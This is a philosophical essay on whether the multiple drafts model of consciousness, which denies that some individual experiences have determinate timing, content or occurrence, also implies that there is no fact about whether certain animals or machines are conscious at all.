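# Indeterminate experiences and indeterminate subjects: what the multiple drafts model implies about who is conscious

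## What are the two claims, and what does "no fact of the matter" mean?

The multiple drafts model is a theory of consciousness that the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the behavioural neurologist Marcel Kinsbourne put forward in their 1992 article *Time and the Observer*. They argued that the brain revises many parallel versions of what a person perceives, and that no single version is the official stream of consciousness. They concluded that some questions about the exact timing and content of a person's experiences have no answer, not just an answer that is hard to find. Other philosophers have made a claim that sounds similar but goes much further, that for some animals or machines there is no answer to whether they are conscious at all.

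Two cases show the difference. In the first, a faint flash appears on a screen for a few hundredths of a second before a larger shape replaces it. The viewer then reports seeing only the shape. Perhaps she experienced the flash and forgot it at once, or perhaps her eyes and parts of her brain responded to it but she never experienced it. The doubt is about whether she experienced the flash, not about whether she is conscious.

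An ant finds its way home, avoids some chemicals and follows others, but it is unclear whether it ever experiences anything. The same is true of a computer program that steers a robot.

One claim is that there is no true answer in the case of the flash, and the other is that there is none for some creatures or machines roughly comparable to an ant. Most people assume that each case has a true answer, even if no experiment could reveal it.

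### Conscious states and conscious creatures

The dispute is about phenomenal consciousness, which a creature has if there is something it is like to be that creature, in the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase. The word "conscious" also has other senses, which are not at issue here. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness* notes, it can mean being awake, or being able to notice and respond to one's surroundings, and many animals are clearly conscious in those senses. Philosophers also use it for having information available for reasoning, and for awareness of oneself.

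*Borderline consciousness* (Schwitzgebel, 2023) defines phenomenal consciousness by example, which is probably the best anyone can do. It is the obvious property shared by the visual sensations you have when you look around at colours and shapes, the mild pain you feel when you pinch the back of your hand, and the thoughts you have when you consider whom you would bring back from the dead if you could. The processes that keep you balanced while you walk seem to lack this property, and so does your knowledge of some past president's term of office while you are not thinking about it.

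Both states and creatures can be conscious. A pain is a conscious state, and the person in pain is a conscious creature. The usual view defines a creature's consciousness through its states. As the philosopher Ned Block explicitly says, for there to be something it is like to be me is for me to have one or more conscious states. Schwitzgebel refines this by counting a system as determinately conscious if it *sometimes* enters determinately conscious states. A person in dreamless sleep is therefore still a conscious creature in this sense, despite not being in a conscious state at the time. A borderline conscious system, on his definition, sometimes enters borderline conscious states but never determinately conscious ones.

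A creature is conscious if at least one of its states is conscious, so one clear experience is enough, however many of its other states are doubtful.

### The local claim

The local claim is about particular experiences, and it has three parts.

The claim about *timing* is that there is no fact about exactly when a content became conscious. In *Escape from the Cartesian Theater*, a reply to their critics, Dennett and Kinsbourne (1992) write that the question of exactly when a person consciously took in some element "admits no non-arbitrary answer". They still regard experiences as real events in the brain that can be located and timed within limits, so there is a fact about whether you heard the door slam this morning or last night. The indeterminacy arises within a span of up to several hundred milliseconds, while different parts of the brain do their separate work on the same stimulus.

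The claim about *content* is that when the brain held several conflicting versions of an experience, there is no fact about exactly what the experience was like. What a person reports depends partly on when someone asks, and Dennett and Kinsbourne deny that one version is true and the others distort it. *Dennett's Multiple Drafts Theory of Consciousness*, a discussion of the model, attributes to Dennett a very broad form of this claim: there are no "fixed facts" about the events and contents of experience other than facts about probes (questions or tasks that draw a response from the subject) and about how the brain binds contents together. That wording is not limited to short intervals, although the perceptual illusions in the 1992 article all unfold within a few seconds at most. A version limited to such intervals is easier to defend.

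For Dennett and Kinsbourne, indeterminate content means that there can be no fact about *which* of several contents was experienced. This differs from content that merely leaves things open. In Schwitzgebel's example, you picture a speckled hen without picturing any definite number of speckles. The experience is sketchy, but it may be entirely determinate that you had it and that it was sketchy in just that way.

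The claim about *occurrence* is that there is sometimes no fact about whether a person experienced a given content, as with the flash on the screen. Dennett and Kinsbourne consider a content that briefly takes part in the dominant activity of the cortex, then fades before it leaves a memory the person could report. One would say that she experienced it and forgot if it lasted long enough, or that she never experienced it if it faded too early. But they see no principled answer to how long is long enough, and no discontinuity in the brain that would mark the boundary.

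The claim about occurrence is the strongest of the three and matters most for what follows. On this claim, there is no fact of the matter about whether an experience occurred, at least for some brain events. A person can accept that an experience has no exact beginning or end and still hold that it definitely occurred.

### The global claim

The global claim is that for some creatures or machines there is no fact about whether they are conscious at all. It is neither determinately true nor determinately false that there is something it is like to be them.

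The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates a modest version of indeterminacy about which creatures are conscious, with a grey zone of borderline animals between clear cases on either side, from a radical version on which the question has no determinate answer for large classes of beings. It distinguishes both from strong illusionism, the view that the concept of phenomenal consciousness doesn't refer to anything, even in humans. On that view the ant's case is determinate, because neither ants nor humans nor anything else has phenomenal consciousness.

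"Local" and "global" are this report's labels, not Dennett's. "Global" is unrelated to global workspace theory, the theory that a content is conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many of its systems at once.

### Four ways to lack an answer

"There is no answer" can mean at least four things, and arguments in this area often go wrong by drifting from one to another.

The most ordinary case is ignorance. Nobody counted the coins that went into a certain fountain last year, and nobody ever will, but there is a fact about whether the number was odd or even. People who say we can't tell whether an ant is conscious often mean only that we don't know the answer, and neither the local nor the global claim follows from that.

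Then there are vague words, such as "bald". Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs does not help. Chin (2015), in *Borderline consciousness, phenomenal consciousness, and artificial consciousness*, says that people faced with such a case hesitate, disagree with one another or change their minds, even though they have the same kinds of information that let them judge other cases with confidence. We could stipulate that anyone with fewer than ten thousand hairs is bald. Philosophers call such a line a sharpening. Many sharpenings are permissible, and whoever picks one is deciding how to use the word, not discovering who is bald.

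A question can also rest on a false presupposition. If you ask a lifelong non-smoker when he gave up cigarettes, no date is correct, because he never smoked. Dennett and Kinsbourne describe their own unanswerable questions in roughly this way, as presupposing boundaries finer than the phenomena allow. They compare them to asking exactly when the British Empire learned of its truce with the United States. Its representatives signed the truce on 24 December 1814, but its troops fought the Battle of New Orleans on 8 January 1815 because the news had not reached them. One can give the hour at which a particular official heard, but the Empire was nothing more than its officials and institutions, and none of those hours is the hour at which the Empire learned. The most anyone can say is that it learned some time between late December and the middle of January.

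The last possibility is that nobody has settled what a word refers to. The philosopher David Papineau, whom Schwitzgebel quotes, gives the example of a traditional Inuit word for whale oil. Traders bring in a petroleum product that looks and works just like whale oil. The old word applies to the new product if it referred to anything with the right look and use, but not if it referred to a substance with a certain biological origin or chemistry. Past speakers never had occasion to choose between these meanings, so there is probably no answer. This differs from baldness because the product is not halfway along a scale, but clearly fits one candidate meaning and clearly doesn't fit the other. Papineau thinks "conscious" is like this, because several physical or functional properties go together in humans and nothing in our use of the word selects one of them. Schwitzgebel calls this *kind indeterminacy*,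 to distinguish it from the *in-betweenness* of the half-bald man. He defends only in-betweenness for consciousness, and thinks the word refers to one definite or nearly definite kind with blurred edges.

The difference affects how philosophers' views are classified. Schwitzgebel lists the philosopher Peter Carruthers among those who reject borderline cases of consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing the same 2019 book, lists him among those who accept radical indeterminacy. Both can be right, because someone can deny that consciousness fades out gradually and still hold that the word "consciousness" has no settled application to other species.

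I would put the local claim under more than one of these headings. Dennett and Kinsbourne talk of mistaken presuppositions, but they also ask how long the fading content must last, which is the same kind of question as how many hairs a person can have and still be bald. They also grant that one could restore the missing distinction by arbitrary decision, as a sharpening does. The global claim usually rests on vagueness or on unsettled reference.

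### A borderline case may still have a fact behind it

Chin warns against reading "borderline" as "no fact of the matter", because philosophers disagree about what vagueness is. Chin sets out four theories, using the octopus as the test case. On one, speakers have never fixed the exact boundaries of "conscious", so the sentence "octopuses are conscious" has no truth value yet, though speakers could give it one by deciding how to use the word. On another, the world itself is unsettled, so there is no fact about whether octopuses have experience. On a third, contextualism, the boundaries of a vague word shift with the conversation, so the sentence is neither true nor false until speakers settle a context.

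Defenders of the remaining theory, epistemicism, including the philosopher Timothy Williamson, hold that vague words do have sharp boundaries. On this view, the way people use "bald" fixes an exact number of hairs at which baldness ends, but nobody can know that number because the difference between it and its neighbours is too small to detect reliably. Every man is either bald or not bald, even if we can never know which, and likewise the octopus either has experience or lacks it.

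An epistemicist can therefore agree that the octopus is a borderline case but reject the global claim. She can likewise say that some exact duration of the flash is long enough, though nobody can discover which. So each claim requires not only vagueness but also a view of vagueness on which borderline cases lack a determinate answer. Schwitzgebel suggests that epistemicists can still take part in the debate by asking whether "conscious" is more like "green", whose boundaries are hard to find and seldom matter, or more like an electron's being in its lowest energy state, which has no borderline cases.

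Writers also use "borderline conscious" in different ways. Schwitzgebel uses it to mean that consciousness is neither determinately present nor determinately absent. Chin uses it for cases where people cannot give a verdict either way, and leaves open whether there is a fact of the matter. Octopuses, fish, frogs, late-stage human foetuses and some patients in a vegetative state are borderline in Chin's weaker sense, because their behaviour and brains resemble those of conscious humans in some respects but not others. That is a good reason to hesitate about them, but it does not establish the global claim. Chin also points out that people expect science to settle whether octopuses are conscious, while nobody expects it to find the minimum number of grains in a heap. If that expectation about octopuses is sound, some of the present hesitation is due to ignorance.

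### Dim experience is still experience

Drowsiness is a bad example of borderline consciousness. Someone who wakes from an anaesthetic may not know where she is or whether she is dreaming, but if she is having a confused stream of experience, she is conscious. *On the Apparent Inconceivability of Borderline Cases of Consciousness* (2021), a post on Schwitzgebel's blog, argues that her case would be borderline only if it were not quite right to say that she is having confused experiences and also not quite right to say that she isn't.

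A reader of the post asked whether their experience during eye surgery under local anaesthetic was a borderline case. They had heard the surgeon talking without taking in the words, and the experience came in patches. Schwitzgebel replied that if there was determinately some experience, however little, the patient was determinately conscious. He added that there might have been borderline moments between the patches, but they would not have been like anything in particular, so they would be very hard to notice or remember.

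Whether consciousness comes in degrees is a separate question from whether it has borderline cases. The philosopher John Searle compared consciousness to a switch combined with a dimmer. On his view, a system is either conscious or not, and a conscious system can be more or less conscious, so there are many degrees but no borderline cases. Chin observes that it is also coherent to have borderline cases without degrees.

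### Four combinations

Since the claims are distinct, one can accept or reject each separately. Not every combination has an obvious representative.

| | Global claim accepted | Global claim rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **Local claim accepted** | Papineau, at least for content | No clear holder |
| **Local claim rejected** | Block, who allows borderline creatures | No single clear holder; Van Gulick opposes the local claim and McGinn the global one |

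Papineau is the safest example of someone who accepts both claims, because Schwitzgebel reports that he argues for indeterminacy both in the contents of consciousness and in what he calls "consciousness as such". He may not accept every part of the local claim, or accept it for Dennett and Kinsbourne's reasons. Dennett is harder to place, because Schwitzgebel cites his 1998 work as a defence of a grey zone, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites his 2017 book as strong illusionism.

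Block, one of the sternest critics of the multiple drafts model, suggested that some of the brain's representations of an event might be phenomenally conscious while others are not, which would give a non-arbitrary way of sorting them. Yet Chin quotes him as saying, also in 1992, that someone who accepts phenomenal consciousness can accept "all sorts of borderline cases" between consciousness and its absence, and later that a fish may be one. He belongs where the table places him only if "borderline" is read in the stronger sense, as a case without a determinate answer. On that reading, his position shows that a person can take the global claim seriously without relying on the multiple drafts model.

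The philosophers Robert Van Gulick and Colin McGinn each reject one of the claims. Van Gulick defended a clear line between phenomenal and non-phenomenal representation in the brain, and thought that neurological evidence could locate it. McGinn holds that a creature is either definitely conscious or definitely not. We can only guess what each thinks of the other claim.

The empty cell at the top right matters most. Someone who held that position would agree that there may be no fact about whether the viewer saw the flash, but would insist that there is always a fact about whether the viewer, the ant or the robot is conscious at all. The position may be coherent even though no one clearly holds it. That depends on whether accepting the local claim commits one to the global claim.

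## What does the multiple drafts argument say has no answer?

Whether the local claim commits anyone to the global one depends on how Dennett and Kinsbourne argue for the local claim, especially what they assume about the person whose experiences they discuss. They begin by asking when an observer becomes aware of something.

### No finish line

At ordinary distances, it is easy to say which of two events you experience first. You see a distant firework before you hear it because its light reaches you before its sound. At this scale, we can treat you as a single point and compare arrival times. This method fails inside the head, because the signals from the eye and the ear don't all travel on to one further point.

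Dennett and Kinsbourne illustrate the problem with a result from the psychologist Ernst Pöppel. The brain takes longer to process light than sound, so at some distance the sound's slower journey should cancel out the light's slower processing. Pöppel put that distance at about 10 metres because people's button presses in response to lights and to sounds differed by 30 to 40 milliseconds, roughly the time sound takes to travel that far. But the button press comes last, and the experience presumably happened earlier, somewhere between the sense organ and the finger. To say when, Pöppel would have had to choose a point in the brain at which to compare arrival times, and the signal that reaches one point first might reach another point second.

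There are many candidates for the moment at which a person becomes aware of a stimulus. The visual system registers that something has appeared, then its shape, and later its colour, its motion and what kind of object it is, with different regions handling different features. Jeannerod and his colleagues found that the moment at which people begin to react to a stimulus also depends on whether they react with the hand or with the voice. Dennett and Kinsbourne doubt that this experiment shows the hand's reaction to be unconscious and the spoken one to express an experience. They say that there is no way of knowing whether the spoken response came before, during or after awareness of the stimulus, and that there is no fact about this to be known.

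Descartes thought that signals from the senses had to reach the pineal gland, near the middle of the brain, to affect an immaterial mind and become conscious. Hardly anyone believes this now, but Dennett and Kinsbourne think that many scientists have dropped the immaterial mind and kept the central place. They call this view Cartesian materialism, and the place the Cartesian Theater. Nothing in the brain's anatomy suggests that the theater exists. It would also explain very little, because an observer there would need all the perceptual abilities that the theory was supposed to explain.

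The distinction between signals coming in from the senses and commands going out to the muscles is clear at the eye and the hand, but it may not hold all the way in. Dennett (1992), in *Temporal anomalies of consciousness*, compares the assumption that there must be a point where one gives way to the other with a common picture of the Laffer curve in economics. Tax rates of 0% and 100% both raise no money, so people tend to imagine a smooth hill with a single peak in between. Martin Gardner pointed out that the curve might have several peaks, because its two ends don't determine the shape of the middle. In the same way, the clear cases at the eye and the hand don't establish that there is a single turning point between them.

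### Orwellian and Stalinesque revision

If the brain had a finish line where perceptions became conscious, every change it made to what a person perceives would come either before the line or after it. Dennett and Kinsbourne call changes before the line "Stalinesque" and changes after it "Orwellian".

Suppose you went to a party on Sunday where nobody wore a hat. Someone then tampers with your brain, and on Monday you vividly remember a woman in a hat. You never experienced her on Sunday, however sure you are that you did. Your experience of the party was accurate, but the tampering has made your memory of it false. Dennett calls this *Orwellian* revision, after the ministry in George Orwell's novel *1984* that rewrites the records of the past.

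*Stalinesque* revision takes its name from Stalin's show trials. A show trial really takes place, and later accounts of it can be accurate, but the evidence presented is false. In perception, the brain adds the false content before the person experiences anything, so she has a false experience and remembers it correctly.

Dennett then shortens the interval. A long-haired woman without glasses runs past you. About a second later, your memory of another long-haired woman, who wore glasses, contaminates your memory of the runner. A minute afterwards, you sincerely report that the runner wore glasses. On this Orwellian account, you briefly saw her without glasses. But the old memory might have interfered while your brain was still processing the sight of her, so that you hallucinated the glasses from the start. It was obvious which kind of revision had happened at the party, but Dennett says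 that for the runner the question "need have no answer".

### The argument in steps

In their reply to commentators, Dennett and Kinsbourne give a shorter version of the argument than in the original article. Put together, the two versions run like this:

1. The brain detects different features of a stimulus in different places and at different times, over a period of up to several hundred milliseconds.
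2. It needs to detect each feature only once. A region that has detected red does not have to send the result to a central observer who detects red again.
3. So there is no finish line, that is, no place or stage at which a content becomes conscious by arriving. Each detection has its own exact time and place, but none of those times is the time at which the person became aware.
4. Orwellian and Stalinesque accounts of an episode differ only over whether the brain revised a content after or before the onset of consciousness.
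5. They therefore describe different possibilities only if that onset has a time at least as exact as the times of the revisions.
6. Within the few hundred milliseconds in which the brain is doing this work, the onset has no such exact time. Nothing makes one account true and the other false, and only an arbitrary decision could restore the difference.

Dennett and Kinsbourne report that the commentators generally agreed that there is no privileged place in the brain where everything comes together. But many of them denied that consciousness therefore has no exact onset. A process can happen in many places at once and still begin at a definite moment, so the lack of a special place doesn't by itself establish the conclusion. Dennett and Kinsbourne need a further argument, which they try to supply in the passage on property K below.

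The conclusion is also stronger than the claim that nobody could ever find out which account is true. The steps above rely on the onset having no exact time, not on our being unable to measure it. The authors do stress that nobody could find out, and some critics accuse them of inferring from this alone that there is nothing to find out.

Dennett and Kinsbourne think that the brain's small, scattered judgements continuously influence one another, that judgements which don't fit tend to drop out, and that a fairly coherent stream results without any further step in which someone appreciates it. They reject three other accounts, which can seem to be the only options if judgements are scattered in this way. If all the judgements are unconscious until some later stage, it is unclear how long each must wait in case of further revision. If each is conscious as soon as the brain makes it, it is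 hard to see why experience isn't a jumble. If some are conscious and others are not, a theorist has to say what separates them.

### Colour phi: timing and content

If two small spots light up one after the other a short distance apart, people see a single spot moving. The philosopher Nelson Goodman asked the psychologist Paul Kolers what would happen if the spots had different colours. Kolers and von Grünau ran the experiment in 1976, with the second spot appearing 200 milliseconds after the first. People reported that a red spot began to move and abruptly turned green about halfway across.

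That is odd, because they seem to see the spot turn green before it reaches the place where the green spot appears, but the brain can't have added the change of colour until it detected the green spot.

On the Stalinesque account, the brain delays the experience, much as broadcasters delay a live programme to cut out swearing. The person experiences nothing until the green spot has appeared and her brain has inserted the missing movement. On the Orwellian account, she experiences a stationary red spot and then a stationary green one. A fraction of a second later, before she can say anything, her brain replaces the memory of this with a memory of movement.

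Timing people's responses would not decide between the two accounts. Dennett imagines asking people to press a button as soon as they experience a red spot. Suppose that they press it just as quickly when a green spot follows as when none does. They must then have begun to respond before the brain detected the green spot, which seems to show that they were already conscious of red, even if they immediately forgot it. But a defender of the Stalinesque account can say that the brain started the button press unconsciously, before the delayed experience began. People can't settle the matter by introspection either, because on both accounts they have the same memory and conviction about what they saw.

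Dennett and Kinsbourne think the puzzle comes from confusing when the brain represents something with when it represents that thing as happening. A letter written on Friday can describe Tuesday's events before Monday's without misleading the reader about which day came first. Similarly, the brain can detect the green spot and only then judge that a spot moved across and changed colour before it arrived. The brain doesn't then have to draw the missing frames and show them to anyone. In the reply, they grant that the brain sometimes does go through intermediate states as if it were tracking a real movement, but they warn against mistaking a signal that something moved for a moving picture.

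In *The color phi phenomenon*, Keuninckx and Cleeremans (2021) simulated very small networks of artificial neurons and found a "ghost" response, located in time and space between the responses to two real stimuli. Such a response therefore needs no elaborate editing machinery. The simulation doesn't show when, or whether, a person would experience it.

According to Dennett and Kinsbourne, there is no fact about whether the viewer was conscious of red before the green spot appeared, which is indeterminacy of timing. There is also no fact about whether she at first experienced a stationary spot or a moving one, which is indeterminacy of content. The case gives no reason to doubt that she saw something.

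### Metacontrast: occurrence

Dennett and Kinsbourne need a different effect for that. In metacontrast masking, a disc appears briefly on a screen, followed by a ring closely surrounding the place where the disc was. With the right timing, viewers report seeing only the ring. The case of the faint flash and the larger shape is a simplified version of this.

On the Orwellian account, the viewer was conscious of the disc, and the ring then erased her memory of it. On the Stalinesque account, the ring interrupted her brain's processing of the disc, so she was never conscious of it. If there is no fact about which account is true, there is no fact about whether she had an experience of the disc.

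Finding that the disc left traces would show that it affected the brain, but not whether anyone experienced it. The neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet and his colleagues ran a similar test with touch. They electrically stimulated the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that relays sensory signals. With some stimuli, people reported no awareness but guessed correctly when the experimenters made them choose. Libet concluded that they had detected the stimulus without awareness. Dennett and Kinsbourne reply that a defender of the Orwellian account would expect the same result, and would say that the people were briefly conscious of the stimulus but could not report it afterwards.

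Someone could take this kind of reply to absurd lengths. Our eyes move constantly, so the image on the retina swings about, yet the world looks steady. Dennett and Kinsbourne mention the "insanely radical" hypothesis that we are conscious of all this swinging and continually forget it. They raise it only to show that no report will ever refute a theorist who may posit as many forgotten experiences as she likes, or one who may posit unlimited unconscious processing.

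I don't think their view makes every unreported brain event a case without an answer. That would follow only if they denied any difference between conscious and unconscious events, and they explicitly accept that there is one.

### Property K

Dennett and Kinsbourne call that difference property K, a placeholder for whatever distinguishes conscious events in the brain from unconscious ones. Drawing on Kinsbourne's work, they suggest that an event with some content becomes conscious if and when it joins a pattern of activity that temporarily dominates the cerebral cortex, the brain's outer layer.

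On this account, a content that dominates the cortex for a long time is clearly conscious, and one that never joins the dominant activity clearly isn't. The disc may fall in between, because its representation might join the dominant pattern for a moment and then fade. Whether that is enough depends on how long the content must take part, how intense the dominance must be, and how far it must exclude everything else. According to the argument, there is no principled threshold for any of these, so nothing in the underlying activity settles whether the Orwellian or the Stalinesque account is right.

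One commentator, Clark, objected that scientists might still discover a functional property, K, that a content must have to be conscious and that puts experiences in an exact order in time. Dennett and Kinsbourne reply that even if K begins fairly suddenly, the theorist who proposes it must still say why K is the mark of consciousness, when other properties of the same events begin slightly earlier or later. A good reason would have to mention what the events do, such as binding features together or affecting memory, speech and action, rather than just announce that events with K "glow in the dark". But the brain does these things at various times and in various places, so they don't pick out one moment as the onset of consciousness.

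They apply this to an example from the journal's editor, who expected the onset of a very simple thought, "pink elephant now", to be easy to time. The brain might form the contents *pink* and *elephant* in different regions at slightly different times, then join them. Does *pink* become conscious before or after it is joined to *elephant*? Neuroscientists could record hundreds of such thoughts and learn exactly when each part formed and when the parts were joined, but they would still need an independent way of saying which of those events was the onset of consciousness. The thinker can't supply one, because every version seems to her like the same simple thought.

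There are two separate arguments here. The first is that K has no exact threshold, in the ordinary way that "bald" has none. The second is that even if some property of the right kind had a sharp onset, nothing would justify treating that onset as the beginning of consciousness. The reply to Clark needs the second argument, which is much more contentious. It assumes that becoming conscious doesn't clearly give an event any powers that it lacked before. On this view, the events that make up an experience have effects that one could time to the millisecond, but they don't start having those effects by passing some test for being conscious.

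Defenders of global workspace theory could disagree here, because they hold that a content gains influence when the brain broadcasts it widely. In reply to Baars and Fehling, two commentators who take this view, Dennett and Kinsbourne accept that the brain does something rather like creating a global workspace, but they reject the assumption that every content is either inside or outside it. They would treat the features that Baars and Fehling list for conscious and unconscious processes as two ends of a range.

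### What the British Empire analogy takes for granted

The analogy with the British Empire is meant to make this less strange. We can say only that the Empire learned of its truce some time between 24 December 1814 and the middle of January 1815. Dennett and Kinsbourne point out that signing the truce and fighting at New Orleans were both official acts of the Empire, the second carried out on the assumption that no truce had been signed. In their view, a person is nothing more than the parts and processes of her nervous system, just as the Empire was nothing more than its parts, so it is a trap to ask exactly when *she*, as opposed to some part of her brain, became aware of something.

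This is a good model of indeterminate timing, but in the example it is a settled fact that the British Empire existed and that it had been informed of the truce by February 1815.

To model the metacontrast case, we have to change the story. Suppose news of a minor agreement reached a single clerk in a distant port, who died that evening, and his papers burned before anyone else read them. There may be no answer to whether the Empire was ever informed, just as there may be none about the disc. Yet the Empire still existed and was informed about many other things.

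A model of the global claim would need yet another change. We might imagine a few towns that share some customs and hold an occasional joint meeting, where it is unclear whether they form a single body that could be informed of anything. Dennett and Kinsbourne don't describe such a case, and nothing they say about the truce requires one.

### Real experiences and short intervals

Several commentators thought the argument implied that consciousness isn't real. Dennett and Kinsbourne found this "curious", because they consider their position straightforwardly realist. Antony suggested that the most charitable reading was that consciousness doesn't exist, but he later arrived at what they call the correct reading, that any boundaries drawn around experiences at the scale of milliseconds are arbitrary. They told another commentator, Lloyd, that real things don't need precise boundaries. Whether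 Dennett held to this realism in his later work is a separate question.

The same reply to Lloyd contains a sentence that could easily be mistaken for the global claim. It says that consciousness *seems* to be all or nothing, but that this doesn't show that it *is*. The all-or-nothing view it rejects is that either the brain has a box containing only consciousness, or consciousness doesn't exist. The sentence is about how contents are organised within a brain, not whether some creatures fall between being conscious and not being conscious.

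They also limit the argument to short intervals. Over longer ones, as the party example shows, we can easily distinguish a false experience from a false memory. The limit follows from the argument itself. Before any part of the brain has responded to a stimulus, the person isn't aware of it on any view. A change that comes well after the brain has finished its initial work is a change to memory. The answer depends on which candidate finish line we choose only between those two points. Similarly, the question of whether the Empire had learned of the truce lacks a clear answer only between its signing and the middle of January.

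Dennett and Kinsbourne don't give an exact length for this period, and it would be strange if they did. Colour phi involves 200 milliseconds, they speak of up to several hundred in general, and the contamination in Dennett's story of the runner happens after about a second. In *Multiple Drafts* (1995), they tentatively accept a commentator, Salter's, suggestion that the editing period averages about 200 milliseconds. But they refuse to treat the figure as a constant, since the brain might edit an expected event more quickly than an ambiguous one.

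In the same response they say that there is no "definitive or archival draft" and that people may go on reinterpreting their memories indefinitely. This doesn't have to remove the time limit. If you reinterpret Sunday's party on Monday, your memory of it may have no final version, but it can still be a fact that you saw no hat on Sunday.

### What the authors deny, affirm and leave open

Dennett and Kinsbourne deny that:

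- the brain has a place or stage at which contents become conscious by arriving;
- one of the brain's versions of an event is the true record of what the person experienced;
- there is always a fact, within the short period of editing, about exactly when a person became conscious of something, exactly what the experience was like, or whether she experienced a given stimulus at all.

They affirm that:

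- experiences are real events in the brain, which one can locate and time within limits;
- the brain's individual detections have exact times and places;
- some property distinguishes conscious events from unconscious ones, even if it has no principled threshold;
- over longer intervals there is a difference between misperceiving something and misremembering it.

Their argument doesn't address:

- whether a creature could have *only* events like the representation of the disc, with no clearly conscious ones;
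- whether property K, or something similar enough to it, is present in animals or machines whose brains or circuits work differently from ours;
- what would make it true or false that such a creature is conscious at all, given that the argument relies on cases where a person can say what she experienced.

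## Does the argument succeed even for single experiences?

Many commentators on the 1992 article still thought that the viewer in the metacontrast experiment either saw the disc or didn't. Some objected that Dennett and Kinsbourne had mistaken a fact nobody can discover for the absence of a fact. Others proposed something in the brain that could settle the question. Neuroscientists have since tested whether brain activity changes suddenly when a person becomes conscious of a stimulus.

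### No test, or no fact?

Lycan, Van Gulick and other commentators accused Dennett and Kinsbourne of verificationism, the doctrine that a claim is neither true nor false if nobody could ever find evidence for or against it. The uncounted coins in the fountain show why this doctrine is hard to believe. Even if no experiment could tell the Orwellian and Stalinesque accounts apart, one of them might still be true. Dennett and Kinsbourne reply that their objection to the accounts is that nothing in the brain would make one true rather than the other. Hurley, a commentator who supported them, added that the critics assume what Dennett and Kinsbourne deny, that experience divides into instants with definite contents. The critics picture the viewer having a definite experience at one instant and being unable to detect it a moment later.

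To assess the reply, suppose we had complete records. A full record of the coins would settle whether their number was odd or even, but a full record of who heard of the truce, and when, wouldn't settle when the British Empire heard of it. Dennett and Kinsbourne think the case of the disc is like that of the truce. A critic can accept the contrast between the coins and the truce but answer that one event in the viewer's brain *was* the start of her experience, so a full record would settle the matter for anyone who knew which event to look for. The dispute is then about whether there is such an event.

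### A sharp property or a special system

Clark thought that scientists might find a property K with a sharp onset. Dennett and Kinsbourne answered that scientists would still need a reason to treat that onset as the start of consciousness.

We would have good reason to identify a moment with the onset of consciousness if a content became available to memory, speech and deliberate action all at that moment, and to none of them before. Physicists similarly identify lightning with an electrical discharge because the discharge explains the flash, the thunder and the damage. Dennett and Kinsbourne deny that contents become available to memory, speech and action all at once, but their denial is partly a claim about neuroscience, so experiments can count against it.

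Block proposed that all conscious events might occur in a single system, which he called a Cartesian Module and which could be spread across the brain. Whether the viewer saw the disc would then depend on whether its representation reached the module. Dennett and Kinsbourne classify this as a Stalinesque theory, because other parts of the brain would work unconsciously and send their results to the module to be experienced. They also ask how anyone could tell which system it was. People's reports fit both accounts of the disc. Even someone watching her own brain through an imaginary "autocerebroscope" would have to rely on her own judgement about what she was experiencing, and Block insists that there is more to phenomenal consciousness than such judgements.

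They give Van Gulick much the same answer. He thought neuroscientists could settle the metacontrast case using independent knowledge of which brain activity goes with phenomenal representation. But researchers get this knowledge by comparing brain activity with what people report, so the same problem arises.

This is a much better answer to Clark than to Block. It may show that nobody could identify the conscious system, but not that there is no such system. To reach the stronger conclusion, Dennett and Kinsbourne must assume that whether a brain event is conscious depends only on what it does. Block rejects this assumption, and complained that they had assumed without argument that phenomenal consciousness doesn't exist. They mostly respond by asking him what phenomenal consciousness is.

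Dennett and Kinsbourne's political example clarifies the disagreement. During the Iran-Contra hearings, Americans asked what President Reagan knew and when he knew it, because they presumed he made the decisions. If his staff really made them, the time he heard about something mattered much less, though there was still such a time because he was one man. Dennett and Kinsbourne think the brain has only staff and no president. Block thinks there may also be a president, even if we can't identify him by his powers. Block would still need contents to enter the system abruptly, because a single system could take them in gradually, leaving some neither clearly inside nor clearly outside it.

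### Dating an experience by a thought about it

The philosopher David Rosenthal's higher-order theory offers the kind of reason that Dennett and Kinsbourne demand. On this theory, a mental state is conscious when the person has a suitable thought that she is in that state. Her brain can represent the disc without her being conscious of it. She becomes conscious of it when she also has a thought that she is seeing a disc, though she needn't notice that thought. Rosenthal's motivation is that a conscious state is one the person is aware of being in, and the thought makes her aware of it.

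If this is right, there is a fact about whether the viewer was conscious of the disc. Suppose her brain represents the disc 80 milliseconds after it appears, and the ring wipes out this representation 70 milliseconds later. If she had already begun to think she was seeing a disc, she was conscious of it and then forgot it, as on the Orwellian account. If she had no such thought, she was never conscious of it, as on the Stalinesque account. In colour phi, it would matter whether her first thought was about seeing a stationary red spot or a moving one. There would be a fact in both cases even if nobody could time the thoughts.

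Rosenthal didn't use the theory this way in his 1992 commentary, at least as Dennett and Kinsbourne describe it. They list him among their supporters because he concluded that any choice between the two accounts would be arbitrary. He returned to the subject in "First-Person Operationalism and Mental Taxonomy", one of the papers Dennett responds to in *Get Real*.

Dennett could answer that the thought is itself a brain process and, like the thought of a pink elephant, may have no exact onset. This reply is not very damaging if the uncertainty lasts only a few milliseconds, since most cases would still have an answer.

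A more serious problem is that the brain may not produce one such thought at a time. Jeannerod's experiment suggested that different processes direct the hand and the voice. If there were also several competing judgements about what the person was seeing, the theory would need a rule for which one fixed her experience. The thought's tense is also a problem. A thought that begins after the ring has wiped out the disc might represent her as *seeing* a disc or as *having just seen* one. Only the first should make for a conscious experience, but it is doubtful that a brain event has so definite a tense over a tenth of a second. The higher-order theory therefore restores the fact about what she experienced only if the brain has fairly discrete thoughts of the right kind, which the multiple drafts model denies.

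### The attentional blink

Global workspace theorists predict the kind of discontinuity that Dennett and Kinsbourne deny. According to global workspace theory, brain regions that exchange signals can reinforce one another's activity, so a stimulus near the limit of perception either sets off strong activity across a wide network or fails to. The theorists call the onset of this activity ignition.

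Claire Sergent and Stanislas Dehaene (2004) tested this in *Is Consciousness a Gradual Phenomenon?* They used the attentional blink, in which people who have just spotted one target in a rapid stream of images often miss another that soon follows. Participants rated the visibility of target words on a continuous scale, so they could have reported intermediate degrees. But they used the scale in an all-or-none way, either identifying a word presented during the blink as well as they would have at other times or not detecting it at all.

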